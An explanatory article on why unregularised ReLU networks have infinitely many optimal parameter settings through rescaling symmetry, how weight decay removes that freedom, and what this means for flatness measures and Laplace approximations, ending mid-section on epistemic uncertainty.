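# Why ReLU networks have infinitely many optimal solutions without regularisation, and how weight decay removes the tie

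## ReLU networks, training loss and weight decay

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) network is an artificial neural network whose units compute max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training searches for weights that bring the network's outputs close to a set of known answers. Without further conditions, there is never a single best set of weights, because multiplying the weights going into a unit by a positive number and dividing the weight coming out of it by the same number gives different weights for exactly the same function. Weight decay, a standard training technique that adds a penalty for large weights, removes this freedom to rescale. Whether it leaves one best network, a handful, or infinitely many depends on the size of the network, the data, and what counts as a different solution.

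### The network

In *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, Petersen and Zech (2024) define a neuron as a function that computes a weighted sum of its numerical inputs, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a fixed function (the activation function) to the result. With ReLU as the activation function, a single input x, a weight of 2 and a bias of −1, the neuron computes max(0, 2x − 1), which is 5 at x = 3 and zero for every x below one half.

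A network with one hidden layer runs m such neurons side by side on the same input, multiplies each neuron's output by a further weight and adds up the results. Ye (2026), in *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning*, writes it as a sum of this form:

f(x) = Σ v_i·max(0, w_i·x), with i running from 1 to m.

Here w_i is the vector of neuron i's incoming weights, w_i·x is the weighted sum of the inputs, v_i is the neuron's outgoing weight, and m is the width of the network. Appending a constant 1 to every input makes the last entry of w_i act as a bias. With d inputs, counting that constant if there is one, the network has m(d + 1) adjustable numbers, called parameters. A parameter setting is one choice of values for all of them.

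Each neuron contributes a function that is flat on one side of a boundary and slopes linearly on the other, so the whole network is a function made of straight pieces that meet at kinks.

### Training loss and optimal solutions

The training data consist of n inputs x_1, …, x_n and the n targets y_1, …, y_n that the network should reproduce. A loss function measures how far an output lies from its target. Petersen and Zech average it over the data and call the result the empirical risk; the more common name is training loss. The standard example is the squared error,

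½·Σ (f(x_j) − y_j)², with j running from 1 to n.

An optimal solution, or global minimiser, is a parameter setting that gives the training objective its lowest possible value. Ye calls a global minimiser strict only if no other setting attains the same value. A ReLU network trained without weight decay has no strict global minimiser.

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points of its graph never goes below the graph, and strictly convex if the line stays above the graph except at its ends. For example, z² is strictly convex, while |z| is convex but not strictly convex. A strictly convex function has at most one minimiser, because if two different points both had the lowest value, the point halfway between them would have an even lower value, which is impossible. This helps explain why having infinitely many minimisers is surprising. However, a function that is convex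 but not strictly convex can have a flat bottom and many minimisers.

Ye works through the example of linear regression, which fits a weighted sum to data without using a ReLU. The squared error is a convex function of the weights, and if the data points are numerous and varied enough, it has exactly one minimiser, given by an explicit formula.

The training loss of a ReLU network is not convex in the weights, because the network's outputs depend on products of weights. For example, a single neuron without bias, with input weight w and output weight v, has squared error ½(v·max(0, w) − 1)² on one training example, x = 1 with target y = 1. Setting w = 2 and v = ½ gives output 1 and loss 0, and so does setting w = ½ and v = 2. Halfway between these settings, at w = v = 1.25, the output is 1.5625 and the loss is about 0.16, whereas a convex loss would be at most 0 there. The loss is still strictly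 convex in the output, and much of what can be proved about these networks comes from combining these two facts.

### What "unique" can refer to

An optimal network can be unique in its parameters, in the function it computes on all possible inputs, or in its outputs on the n training inputs, which are usually called the model fit. The parameters determine the function, and the function determines the model fit, so unique parameters imply a unique function, and a unique function implies a unique model fit. The reverse implications need not hold.

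Different parameter settings can compute the same function. The neuron with w = 2 and v = ½ and the neuron with w = ½ and v = 2 both compute max(0, x) at every x, not only at the training input. Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, call two networks functionally equivalent when they agree on the whole input domain. Swapping two neurons together with all their weights also gives an equivalent network, because the sum stays the same. A network of m different neurons therefore has m! orderings that compute the same function.

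The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) mentions a less obvious case, a single neuron max(0, ax + b) with a = 0. Its output is zero everywhere whether b = 0 or b = −1, yet neither reordering neurons nor multiplying parameters by positive numbers turns one setting into the other.

Two different functions can also have the same model fit. Suppose the training data are x = 1 with target 1 and x = 2 with target 2. The network max(0, x) fits both points exactly, and so does the two-neuron network max(0, x) − max(0, −x), which is the straight line f(x) = x. At x = −1, the first network outputs 0 and the second outputs −1. The training loss depends only on the model fit, so it is zero for both networks and can't help a user who cares about negative inputs choose between them. Zhao and colleagues similarly distinguish parameter changes that preserve the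 function on all inputs from changes that preserve it only on a particular batch of data.

The model fit, the function and the parameters need to be kept separate, because a theorem can prove that one is unique and leave open whether another is. For example, even if the model fit is unique, infinitely many functions could still produce it, and infinitely many parameter settings could produce each function.

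### Weight decay

The Euclidean norm ‖w‖ of a vector is its ordinary length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Weight decay adds the squared lengths of all the weights to the quantity that training minimises, which becomes

training loss + (β/2)·Σ (‖w_i‖² + v_i²).

The number β > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. Adding such a penalty to a loss is called regularisation, and a problem with β = 0 is unregularised. Weight decay is named for its effect on gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction in which the objective falls fastest. The slope of the penalty with respect to each weight is β times that weight, so every step shrinks each weight by a fixed small fraction, in addition to the change due to the training loss.

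In the two-point example, networks with the same training loss have different penalties. With all non-zero weights equal to 1 or −1, the single neuron max(0, x) has a sum of squared weights of 2, so its penalty is β. The straight line needs a second neuron, so its penalty is 2β.

Weight decay also moves the optimum. Apte (2026), in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, illustrates this with a single weight w and the loss (a/2)(w − c)². Without weight decay, gradient descent should end at w = c. With weight decay of strength λ, it ends at ac/(a + λ), which is closer to zero; for a = c = 1 and λ = 0.1, that is about 0.91. The optimal solutions of the regularised problem are therefore generally not optimal for the original one. Saying that weight decay "picks" one of the original solutions is accurate only in the limit of a very weak penalty. For any β, however, networks that compute the same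 function have the same training loss, so the one with the smaller penalty has the lower regularised loss.

Making solutions unique is a side effect of weight decay, not the reason people use it. According to Apte, it was originally used to prevent overfitting, in which a network does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. Large models now train on far more data points than they have weights, which makes overfitting unlikely. Apte names steadier training and a lower final loss as the main benefits today.

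Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, give a similar history and report that a weight decay strength of 0.1 has become a kind of default for language models. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different strengths. With 20 training tokens (word fragments) per parameter, the best strengths for reducing loss on held-out text were between 0.5 and 1.0. With 140 tokens per parameter, 0.1 did better than the larger values they tried. Models trained with more than the default also learned new tasks better in later training, in one setting despite a higher loss beforehand.

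Weight decay still serves its older purpose when data are scarce. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which standard billion-parameter language models, which predict text one token at a time, made 96 passes over the same billion tokens. Removing weight decay made both validation loss and benchmark scores much worse.

These results explain why the regularised problem is the realistic one to study, but their exact numbers do not carry over to it. Large language models mostly use decoupled weight decay, which shrinks the weights outside the gradient step. For optimisers such as AdamW, this is not equivalent to adding the penalty above.

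### The claim

In the introduction to *Exploring the Loss Landscape of Regularized Neural Networks via Convex Duality* (ICLR 2025), Kim, Mishkin and Pilanci write that the unregularised problem with ReLU activation always has infinitely many optimal solutions. They attribute this to positive homogeneity, the property of ReLU that makes rescaling a neuron possible. Regularising the weights, they write, "breaks this tie and we may not have infinitely many optimal solutions."

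The claim is about optimal parameter settings, which Kim and colleagues define separately from optimal functions. They count two settings as different even if they differ only in the order of the neurons, which is why the claim is worded in terms of "infinitely many" solutions and not a unique one. Reordering the neurons doesn't change the sum of squared weights, so weight decay penalises all m! orderings of a network's m neurons equally. Normally, then, the most it can do is make the number of optimal solutions finite.

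The claim that ReLU networks have infinitely many optimal solutions without regularisation is stronger than the claim that weight decay removes the tie, because it always holds if an optimal solution exists. One does exist with squared error. With some common classification losses, the training loss can keep falling towards a value that no parameter setting reaches, so no optimal solution exists.

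Weight decay does not always leave a single optimal solution. *Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and ℓ2-regularization on the loss landscape* (Eshima and Yamada, 2026) derives the complete set of optimal solutions for a simple case with squared error, a single input, no bias, and training inputs on both sides of zero. Without a penalty, a wide enough network of m neurons has an unbounded set of optimal weights with dimension 2m − 2. With a penalty too weak to force all the weights to zero, the set is bounded and its dimension drops to m − 2. For 100 neurons, which have 200 weights between them, the dimension falls from 198 to 98. Weight decay removes one dimension per neuron, which is the freedom to rescale that neuron. Rescaling does not explain the remaining 98 dimensions of equally good networks.

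## Positive homogeneity: rescaling a neuron without changing the network

A function σ of one number is positively homogeneous if

σ(cz) = c·σ(z) for every number z and every c > 0.

Multiplying the input of ReLU by a positive factor c multiplies its output by c, so max(0, cz) = c·max(0, z). If z is positive, cz is positive too, and both sides equal cz. If z is zero or negative, so is cz, and both sides equal 0.

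Rescaling a neuron means multiplying its incoming weights and bias by some c > 0 and dividing its outgoing weights by c. Positive homogeneity makes the two changes cancel:

(v/c)·max(0, cw·x) = (v/c)·c·max(0, w·x) = v·max(0, w·x).

The equality holds for every input x, so the rescaled neuron contributes the same function. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) calls this freedom the positive-scaling symmetry. Other authors call it rescaling symmetry or gauge freedom.

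### An example with a bias

A neuron with input weight 2, bias −1 and outgoing weight 3 contributes 3·max(0, 2x − 1) to the output. This is zero up to x = ½ and equals 6x − 3 after that, so at x = 3 it is 15. Rescaling by c = 4 changes the input weight to 8, the bias to −4 and the outgoing weight to ¾. The contribution at x = 3 is now ¾·20, which is still 15, and the kink is still at x = ½.

The bias has to be scaled by the same factor as the input weight. If the bias stayed at −1, the kink would move to x = ⅛ and the value at x = 3 would be ¾·23 = 17.25.

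Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval (2026), in *Path-conditioned training*, use the same kind of one-neuron network to show that rescaling preserves both the outgoing weight times the input weight (3·2 = ¾·8 = 6) and the outgoing weight times the bias (3·(−1) = ¾·(−4) = −3). These products are the slope and intercept of the line the neuron follows when it is on.

The products do not determine which side of the kink is active. Rescaling with c = −1 gives an input weight of −2, a bias of 1 and an outgoing weight of −3. The products are still 6 and −3, but −3·max(0, 1 − 2x) follows the line 6x − 3 to the left of ½ and is zero to the right. At x = 3 it gives 0 instead of 15. Rescaling by a negative factor therefore changes the function, because max(0, −z) differs from −max(0, z). At z = 1, the first is 0 and the second is −1.

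*Notes on the Symmetries of 2-Layer ReLU-Networks*, by Petzka, Trimmel and Sminchisescu, examines how a ReLU neuron can swap its active and inactive sides without changing the network's output. Since max(0, z) = z + max(0, −z), another part of the network must add the linear term z.

### One free factor for each hidden neuron

In a network with one hidden layer, each of the m neurons can have its own factor, because rescaling one neuron does not change the others' weights. In a deeper network, a weight from hidden neuron i to hidden neuron j is both an outgoing weight of i and an incoming weight of j, so it is multiplied by c_j/c_i. Deng and colleagues write this rule in matrix form for networks of any depth and show that it preserves the function. Each hidden neuron's output is multiplied by its own factor, and the weights of the next layer cancel that factor.

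For example, a chain of two hidden neurons with weights 2, 3 and 5 computes 5·max(0, 3·max(0, 2x)), which is 30x for positive x. Rescaling the neurons by factors c_1 = 2 and c_2 = 10 changes the weights to 4, 15 and ½, whose product is still 30. Lebeurrier and colleagues generalise this to any ReLU network. Rescaling preserves the product of the weights along every path to an output, because each factor on the path multiplies one weight and divides the next. The image classifier ResNet-18 has around 10^53 such paths.

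Some architectures have fewer free rescaling factors than individual activations. A convolutional layer applies the same filter at every position of an image, so Deng and colleagues count one factor per channel (the set of outputs of one filter), regardless of image size. A residual block adds its input to its output, so both must be scaled by the same factors, and only the channels inside the block can be rescaled freely.

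### The rescaling orbit

The rescaling orbit of a parameter setting is the set of all settings reachable from it by rescaling its hidden neurons. Pal and Rai call it the ReLU scale orbit and define it with one positive number per hidden neuron in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026). Every setting belongs to exactly one orbit, and all settings on an orbit compute the same function.

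The orbit of the neuron with w = 2, v = ½ and no bias consists of all pairs with wv = 1 and w > 0, which form one branch of a hyperbola. Along this branch, w can grow without limit while v shrinks towards zero, or the other way round. The branch is curved, so the point halfway between (2, ½) and (½, 2) is not on it, which is why averaging those two perfect solutions gave an imperfect one. Pairs on the other branch, such as w = −2 and v = −½, give a different function, −max(0, −x).

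With one hidden layer, the orbit has one dimension for each neuron with at least one non-zero weight. Rescaling a neuron whose weights are all zero changes nothing. So m neurons usually give an m-dimensional orbit, and weight decay removed these m dimensions in Eshima and Yamada's one-input example. In a deeper network with H hidden neurons, the orbit has dimension H as long as every hidden neuron connects to an input, a bias or an output through a chain of non-zero weights.

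The orbit is infinite whatever the size of the network, but the share of parameter space's dimensions it occupies depends on the network's shape. Deng and colleagues calculate that in a wide network with one hidden layer and d inputs (not counting the constant input for the bias), the H rescaling directions account for roughly 1/(d + 2) of the dimensions. With a single input, this is close to a third. In a deep network whose layers all have width W, the share is about 1/(W + 1).

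Settings on the same orbit make the same predictions, but their gradients can differ. If rescaling makes a weight four times as large, a fixed change to it has a quarter of the effect, so its gradient is a quarter of what it was. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) gives an example from a language model. Attention, the part of the model that computes how strongly each token draws on the others, multiplies two sets of weighted sums called queries and keys. Multiplying the query weights by a factor and dividing the key weights by the same factor therefore leaves the result unchanged. Kim rescaled the attention heads of an ELECTRA model trained to tell positive from negative film reviews, without changing its predictions. Kim then removed 22 heads from each version, ranking them by the size of their gradients. The two rankings disagreed on four of the 22, and the pruned models reached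 50.92% and 94.84% accuracy.

### Which activation functions have the property

A positively homogeneous function of one variable consists of two straight half-lines that meet at the origin, and only their slopes can be chosen freely. Setting z = 1 gives σ(c) = c·σ(1), so σ is a straight line on the positive side. Setting z = −1 shows the same for the negative side, and σ(0) = c·σ(0) for every c > 0, so σ(0) = 0. ReLU has slope 0 on the negative side and 1 on the positive side. Leaky ReLU replaces the 0 with a small positive slope, the absolute value has slopes −1 and 1, and a linear unit has the same slope on both sides.

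No curved activation is positively homogeneous. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), fails at z = 0, where it equals ½ rather than 0. For tanh, doubling the input from 1 to 2 raises the output from 0.76 to 0.96, not to 1.52. GELU multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Its graph looks much like ReLU's, but it gives 0.84 at z = 1 and 1.95 at z = 2, where homogeneity would require 1.68. The discrepancy becomes tiny far from zero, so rescaling a GELU neuron can nearly preserve the function, but never exactly.

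The table lists the factors, other than 1, that leave a neuron's function unchanged.

| Activation | Formula | Factors c that work | New outgoing weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, z) | all c > 0 | v/c |
| Leaky ReLU | max(z, αz), with 0 < α < 1 | all c > 0 | v/c |
| Absolute value | max(z, −z) | all c except 0 | v divided by c without its sign |
| Linear unit | z | all c except 0 | v/c |
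| Squared ReLU | max(0, z)² | all c > 0 | v/c² |
| tanh | tanh(z) | −1 | −v |
| Sigmoid, GELU | see above | none | none |

Squared ReLU is homogeneous of degree 2, so multiplying its input by a positive number c multiplies its output by c². Zhao and colleagues treat such functions together with ReLU, because a neuron can still be rescaled if its outgoing weight is divided by the same power of c.

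*Mathematics of Deep Learning* (Vidal, Bruna and colleagues, 2017) points out that max pooling, which outputs the largest of several numbers, is positively homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all the numbers by the same positive factor multiplies the output by that factor. In a convolutional network, the numbers normally come from the same channel, so rescaling the channel multiplies them all by the same factor, which pooling passes on to the next layer.

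Linear units have more freedom than the table shows, because an invertible matrix can mix all the neurons of a linear layer without changing the network's output if its inverse is applied to the next layer's weights. Petzka and colleagues found that this can also happen inside a deep ReLU network. From the second hidden layer on, a neuron's inputs are never negative, so a neuron with only positive incoming weights and no negative bias never switches off and behaves like a linear unit. Two such neurons can be mixed in ways that rescaling can't reproduce. In a small network that Petzka and colleagues trained on handwritten digits, about half of each neuron's incoming weights were negative, so such neurons seem to be rare.

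### Activations in current models

Plain ReLU is still common outside language models. *CoLLM* (2026), for instance, describes a particle physics toolkit that uses it by default in hidden layers. According to *Prox* (2026), gated units have largely replaced ReLU and GELU in language models, and the most widely adopted is SwiGLU, which Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral use.

A gated unit multiplies two weighted sums of the same input after passing one of them through an activation function. A single SwiGLU channel contributes

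v·(a·x)·SiLU(g·x), where SiLU(z) is z times the sigmoid of z.

Because no activation function acts on the linear branch a·x, multiplying a by c and dividing v by c leaves the output unchanged. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) gives the general rule for a whole layer, in which each channel can have any non-zero factor, including a negative one, which would fail for a plain ReLU neuron. The gate weights g can't be rescaled this way because SiLU is not positively homogeneous. A SwiGLU layer therefore has one free factor per channel, just as a ReLU layer has one per neuron, and in *Dead-Direction Conditioners*, Shirodkar (2026) builds an optimiser that handles both in the same way. The same argument applies to GeGLU, which uses GELU in the gate. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal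 Separation* (2026) tests GeGLU on a Gemma model.

NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, a language model with 31.6 billion parameters, uses squared ReLU (*Nemotron 3 Nano*, 2025). Later designs may use a different activation. *Training nGPT* (2026) compared squared ReLU with SwiGLU in a Nemotron-style architecture and found that SwiGLU gave about 1% lower training loss at the largest scale.

Some recent models limit the linear branch, which breaks the rescaling symmetry. *Kimi K3*, the model card of an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, lists the activation SiTU-GLU. The formula in *GC-MoE K3* (2026) replaces the linear branch's value s with 25·tanh(s/25), which is 0.9995 at s = 1 but only 24.1 at s = 50. When s = 1, multiplying the linear weights by 50 and dividing the outgoing weight by 50 would therefore cut the neuron's contribution roughly in half. Only the sign flip, c = −1, still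 leaves the network exactly unchanged.

*InfiX-V1* (2026) reports that the developers clamped the outputs of both branches at 16 after spikes appeared in the training loss. This limit is well above the outputs' 99th percentile, so it matters less in ordinary use. Rescaling still preserves the network's outputs on any inputs for which the linear branch stays within the limit before and after the change.

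### Permutations, sign flips and scaling all weights together

Permuting neurons preserves the function with any activation, but it gives only a finite number of settings, with no continuous path of equivalent networks between them. Deng and colleagues proved that rescaling and permutation are the only general symmetries of ReLU and Leaky ReLU networks whose hidden layers each have at least two neurons or channels. That is, any sufficiently smooth map of the whole parameter space that never changes the function must combine one fixed permutation with positive rescalings. Individual settings can have extra freedom. For example, a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero can have any incoming weights.

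Sign flips in a tanh network also produce only finitely many equivalent settings. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the signs of a tanh neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights preserves its contribution. A layer of m such neurons has 2^m sign choices and m! orderings, so three neurons give 48 equivalent settings. Petzka and colleagues cite a theorem by Chen and others that tanh networks have no other analytic symmetries, meaning ones that a power series can describe. A typical tanh network therefore lacks the infinite families of equivalent settings that rescaling creates in every ReLU network.

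Unlike rescaling a single neuron, multiplying all the weights of a ReLU network by the same c > 0 changes the network's function, and in general its training loss, because no later weight is divided by c to compensate. In a network without biases, each layer of weights contributes one factor of c, so L layers multiply the output by c^L. Doubling the weights in the chain above from 2, 3 and 5 to 4, 6 and 10 raises the output from 30x to 240x, a factor of 2³. With one hidden layer, the output is multiplied by c² even if there are hidden biases, provided that they are also multiplied by c.

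## The infinite set of optimal solutions without regularisation

Suppose some parameter setting attains the lowest possible training loss. The loss depends on the parameters only through the network's outputs on the training inputs, and rescaling a hidden neuron doesn't change the output for any input. Every other setting on the same rescaling orbit therefore has the same loss and is also optimal.

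The orbit is infinite if at least one neuron has a non-zero weight. If w_i is not zero, every factor c gives a different vector c·w_i, and its length grows without limit as c grows. If v_i is not zero, the magnitude of v_i/c grows without limit as c approaches zero. An unregularised ReLU network that has an optimal solution therefore has infinitely many, including some with arbitrarily large weights.

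This argument holds for any number of neurons, any data set, and any loss function that compares outputs with targets. More training data can't remove the tie, because rescaled networks also give the same outputs on every new input.

### When the best network outputs zero

Rescaling a network whose weights are all zero changes nothing, so it produces no other settings. The all-zero setting can be optimal, for example when all the targets are zero, but it is never the only optimal setting, because a network whose outgoing weights are all zero outputs zero whatever its incoming weights are.

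With a single neuron and one training example, x = 1 with target 0, the squared error ½(v·max(0, w))² is zero when v = 0 or w ≤ 0. The optimal set is therefore the half-plane w ≤ 0 plus the ray where v = 0 and w > 0. A neuron with negative w is off at x = 1, so neither of its weights affects the training loss. This, rather than rescaling, explains the half-plane. Larger networks have the same freedom whenever a neuron is off at every training input, although changing its weights can alter the network's output at other inputs.

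### Whether an optimal solution exists

A network's outputs on the n training inputs form a point in n-dimensional space, and the squared-error loss is half the squared distance from that point to the targets (y_1, …, y_n). Training therefore amounts to finding the attainable point closest to the targets. A closest point exists if the set of attainable points is closed, meaning it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its points. According to *Deep ReLU Networks Can Fail the Best Approximation Property* (2026), the loss of a ReLU network with one hidden layer and one output has a global minimum for every finite data set. If the network has at least as many neurons as data points, and no two inputs coincide, it can fit all the targets and the minimum is zero. Dereich and Kassing (2023), in *On the existence of optimal shallow feedforward networks with ReLU activation*, prove that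 a minimum also exists when the target is a continuous function instead of a finite list of values. For networks with more hidden layers, the loss can lack a minimum.

Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, by contrast has no optimal solution if the network can classify every training example correctly. For two classes with labels y = 1 and y = −1, the loss on each example is log(1 + e^(−y·f(x))). This is positive for every finite output and falls towards zero as the output moves further to the correct side. Once the network classifies every example correctly, doubling its outgoing weights doubles every output and lowers the loss. For a single example with label 1, outputs of 1, 5 and 10 give losses of about 0.31, 0.0067 and 0.000045.

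*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) proves that if some linear classifier gets every example right, gradient descent drives the loss to zero, but no finite weights have zero loss. *Does a sparse ReLU network training problem always admit an optimum?* (2023) points out that softmax with cross-entropy (the version for several classes) has no optimum for networks of any architecture, even with a single training example. Dereich and Kassing note that when no minimum exists, every sequence of parameters whose loss approaches its greatest lower bound diverges to infinity.

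In these cases no optimal solution exists, so the claim by Kim and colleagues does not apply. Rescaling still gives every setting infinitely many equally good alternatives, but there is always a better setting that rescaling can't reach.

Cross-entropy can still have a minimum when some labels contradict each other. Suppose the input x = 1 occurs four times in the training data, three times with label 1 and once with label −1. The total cross-entropy is lowest when the output is log 3, or about 1.10. A single neuron produces this output at every point on the curve wv = log 3 with w > 0, so there are again infinitely many optimal solutions.

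### One neuron and one data point

The one-neuron network from the first section, with training input 1 and target 1, is simple enough to work out completely. Its loss is

L(w, v) = ½(v·max(0, w) − 1)².

If w ≤ 0, the neuron is off and the loss is ½. The loss is zero exactly on the curve v = 1/w with w > 0, which is the orbit from the previous section. With more neurons and data points on a line, the optimal set has more dimensions, which a later section describes.

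The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, measures how the loss curves around a point. For w > 0, it has v² and w² on the diagonal and 2wv − 1 off the diagonal. On the optimal curve, wv = 1, so the off-diagonal entries are 1 and the determinant is w²v² − 1 = 0. The eigenvalues of a 2 × 2 matrix multiply to its determinant and add up to the sum of its diagonal, so here they are 0 and w² + v².

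Each eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss in one direction. The curvature is zero in the direction (w, −v), which runs along the curve of optimal solutions, and w² + v² in the direction (v, w), which crosses the curve at a right angle. The table compares three points on the curve. The network computes max(0, x) at all three.

| w | v | Non-zero eigenvalue | Loss after a step of length 0.1 across the curve |
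|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.011 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.25 | 0.022 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 100.01 | 0.50 |

The same small error in the weights is almost harmless at w = 1, but at w = 10 it is as bad as switching the neuron off. In this example, the non-zero eigenvalue equals the sum of squared weights, so the flattest solution also has the smallest weights.

### Flat directions in larger networks

In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron with a non-zero weight adds a dimension to the orbit. The Hessian at a minimum, if it exists there, therefore has at least one zero eigenvalue for each such neuron. Deng and colleagues use the corresponding count for networks of any depth: with S parameters and H hidden neurons, at most S − H independent small changes to the parameters can change the function.

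Trained networks have far more flat directions than rescaling produces. Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, reviews experiments in which most eigenvalues cluster near zero and only a few lie well away from it. In a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, rescaling accounts for 200 zero eigenvalues, but there are 10,000 weights between the two layers alone. A shortage of data doesn't fully explain the cluster either, because the cluster persists when training examples far outnumber parameters. Arjevani attributes it to symmetries of the Hessian at a nearby reference configuration, which rescaling and permutation do not account for.

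### Sharp and flat minima

Many researchers have suspected that networks at flat minima generalise better to new data. The idea goes back at least to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber in 1997. The intuition is that the weights at a flat minimum can be specified less precisely, so the network takes less information to describe and is less likely to have overfitted.

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) uses rescaling to show that common definitions of flatness don't support this reasoning. One definition is the volume of the connected region around a minimum in which the loss stays within ε of its lowest value. In the one-neuron example, that region lies between two hyperbolas and has infinite area, however small ε is. The paper proves that the volume is infinite for every minimum of a network with one hidden layer, unless a whole layer of weights is zero.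 By this definition, all such minima are equally flat.

Measures based on the Hessian have the opposite problem. Rescaling that multiplies a neuron's incoming weights by c divides the second derivatives for those weights by c² and multiplies those for the outgoing weights by c². Unless the Hessian is zero, rescaling can make its largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large. Ignoring a few large eigenvalues may not help, because rescaling the layers of a deep network can make many of them large at once, as Dinh and colleagues also proved.

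Another definition of sharpness is the largest increase in loss within a distance ε of the minimum. Rescaling can shrink the incoming weights until their norm is ε, so that a network with zero incoming weights lies within that distance. With ε = 0.1, the one-neuron solution w = 0.1, v = 10 is within ε of w = 0, where the loss is ½. Dinh and colleagues could not construct a similar counterexample for a variant restricted to a random subspace.

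These results prove that sharp minima can generalise well, but they don't show that training tends to find such minima. Dinh and colleagues accept that, among the minima that standard algorithms reach, flatter ones tended to generalise better. They object to explaining this by flatness alone, because an arbitrary choice of scaling can change the flatness of any given function.

Later work mostly changes the measure. *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020) proposes a measure for a chosen layer and proves that it stays the same when all of a neuron's incoming weights are multiplied by a common factor. In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) multiply each entry of the Hessian by the absolute values of the two weights it corresponds to. In the one-neuron example, this makes all four entries 1, so the eigenvalues are 0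 and 2 at every point of the optimal curve.

*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) instead measures distance between settings by how much the predicted probabilities change. Its main lemma is that the resulting sharpness does not depend on the parametrisation, whereas the trace of the Hessian (the sum of its eigenvalues) can become arbitrarily large or small. In the one-neuron example, the trace can become arbitrarily large but not arbitrarily small, because w² + v² is at least 2 when wv = 1.

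A measure that is unaffected by rescaling may still predict generalisation poorly. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) calls such invariance necessary but not sufficient. In the synthetic tasks of *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025), both sharp and flat models could generalise perfectly, depending on the shape of the boundary they had to learn between classes.

Cheng and colleagues tested 16 pairs of measures, each combining sharpness with network complexity. They counted how often a network that was both flatter and simpler than another generalised worse. Suitable pairs worked well in many settings, especially when sharpness meant the effect of sizeable rather than infinitesimal changes to the weights, but some settings remained unexplained. The length of the weight vector, which rescaling can change at will, was still a useful measure of complexity in some cases, such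 as networks trained by stochastic gradient descent with weight decay. A plausible reason is that weight decay keeps different networks at comparable scalings.

### Gaussian approximations to the posterior

Bayesian methods represent uncertainty about the weights with a probability distribution called the posterior, which combines a prior distribution with the fit to the data. Training without regularisation corresponds to a uniform prior. In the one-neuron example, this prior gives no valid posterior, because the probability along the infinite curve can't be made to add up to 1. A Gaussian prior centred on zero, which corresponds to weight decay, gives a valid posterior.

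The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on the trained weights. Its width depends on the curvature of the loss and on the prior precision λ, which sets how tightly the prior concentrates around zero. Users often choose λ by maximising an estimate of the marginal likelihood, the probability of the training data under the model after averaging over the weights. Pal and Rai show that this estimate changes along a rescaling orbit because both the curvature and the sum of squared weights change.

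They derive a formula for the one-neuron model. With the data point (1, 1) and a noise variance of 1, it becomes

λ = ½(√(q² + 4) − q), where q = w² + v².

This gives 0.41 at w = 1 and 0.01 at w = 10, which differ by a factor of about 40 even though both settings compute the same function. The estimated variance of the output at x = 1 also changes, from 0.83 to 1.00.

Pal and Rai solve the problem by moving every network to a standard point on its orbit before fitting the Gaussian. Their procedure rescales each neuron until

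(length of its incoming weights)^(1−γ) = (length of its outgoing weights)^γ.

The incoming weights have length 1 when γ = 0, the outgoing weights have length 1 when γ = 1, and the two lengths are equal when γ = ½. In a deep network, rescaling one neuron affects its neighbours in the previous and next layers, so the procedure sweeps through the network repeatedly. It converged within 200 sweeps in all the reported experiments, but for values of γ strictly between 0 and 1, a proof of convergence exists only for γ = ½. The marginal likelihood is then used to select both γ and λ.

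To test the method, Pal and Rai made 20 rescaled copies of a network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing. The copies computed the same function, but the standard method gave values of λ that differed by a factor of up to 4.1, and the resulting probabilities for a class differed by up to 0.26. After the correction, the probabilities agreed to within about one part in a million.

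The choice between models can also depend on the scaling. Of two networks for classifying CIFAR-10 images, the one with 64 neurons per layer had a higher corrected marginal likelihood than the one with 128. When Pal and Rai rescaled the narrow network strongly and the wide one mildly, the standard method selected the wide network in all 400 comparisons.

These tests use random rescalings that ordinary training may never produce. When Pal and Rai retrained the Fashion-MNIST network instead of rescaling it, the standard deviation of log λ was only 0.016, compared with 0.356 for the rescaled copies. Even without artificial rescaling, the correction roughly halved the calibration error (the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy) of a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, from 0.248 to 0.130. It made almost no difference to the predictions of three larger ResNets, whose scaling was already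 close to the standard one. Those networks contain normalisation layers, which break the rescaling symmetry, so Pal and Rai could apply the method only to the last layer.

### Uncertainty that more data does not remove

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, so more data should normally reduce it. In *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, Rügamer (2026) argues that uncertainty about the weights can persist even when the data fully determine the function. Rügamer analyses networks with one hidden layer and a Gaussian prior, comparing the variance of the predictions with the variance of the weights.

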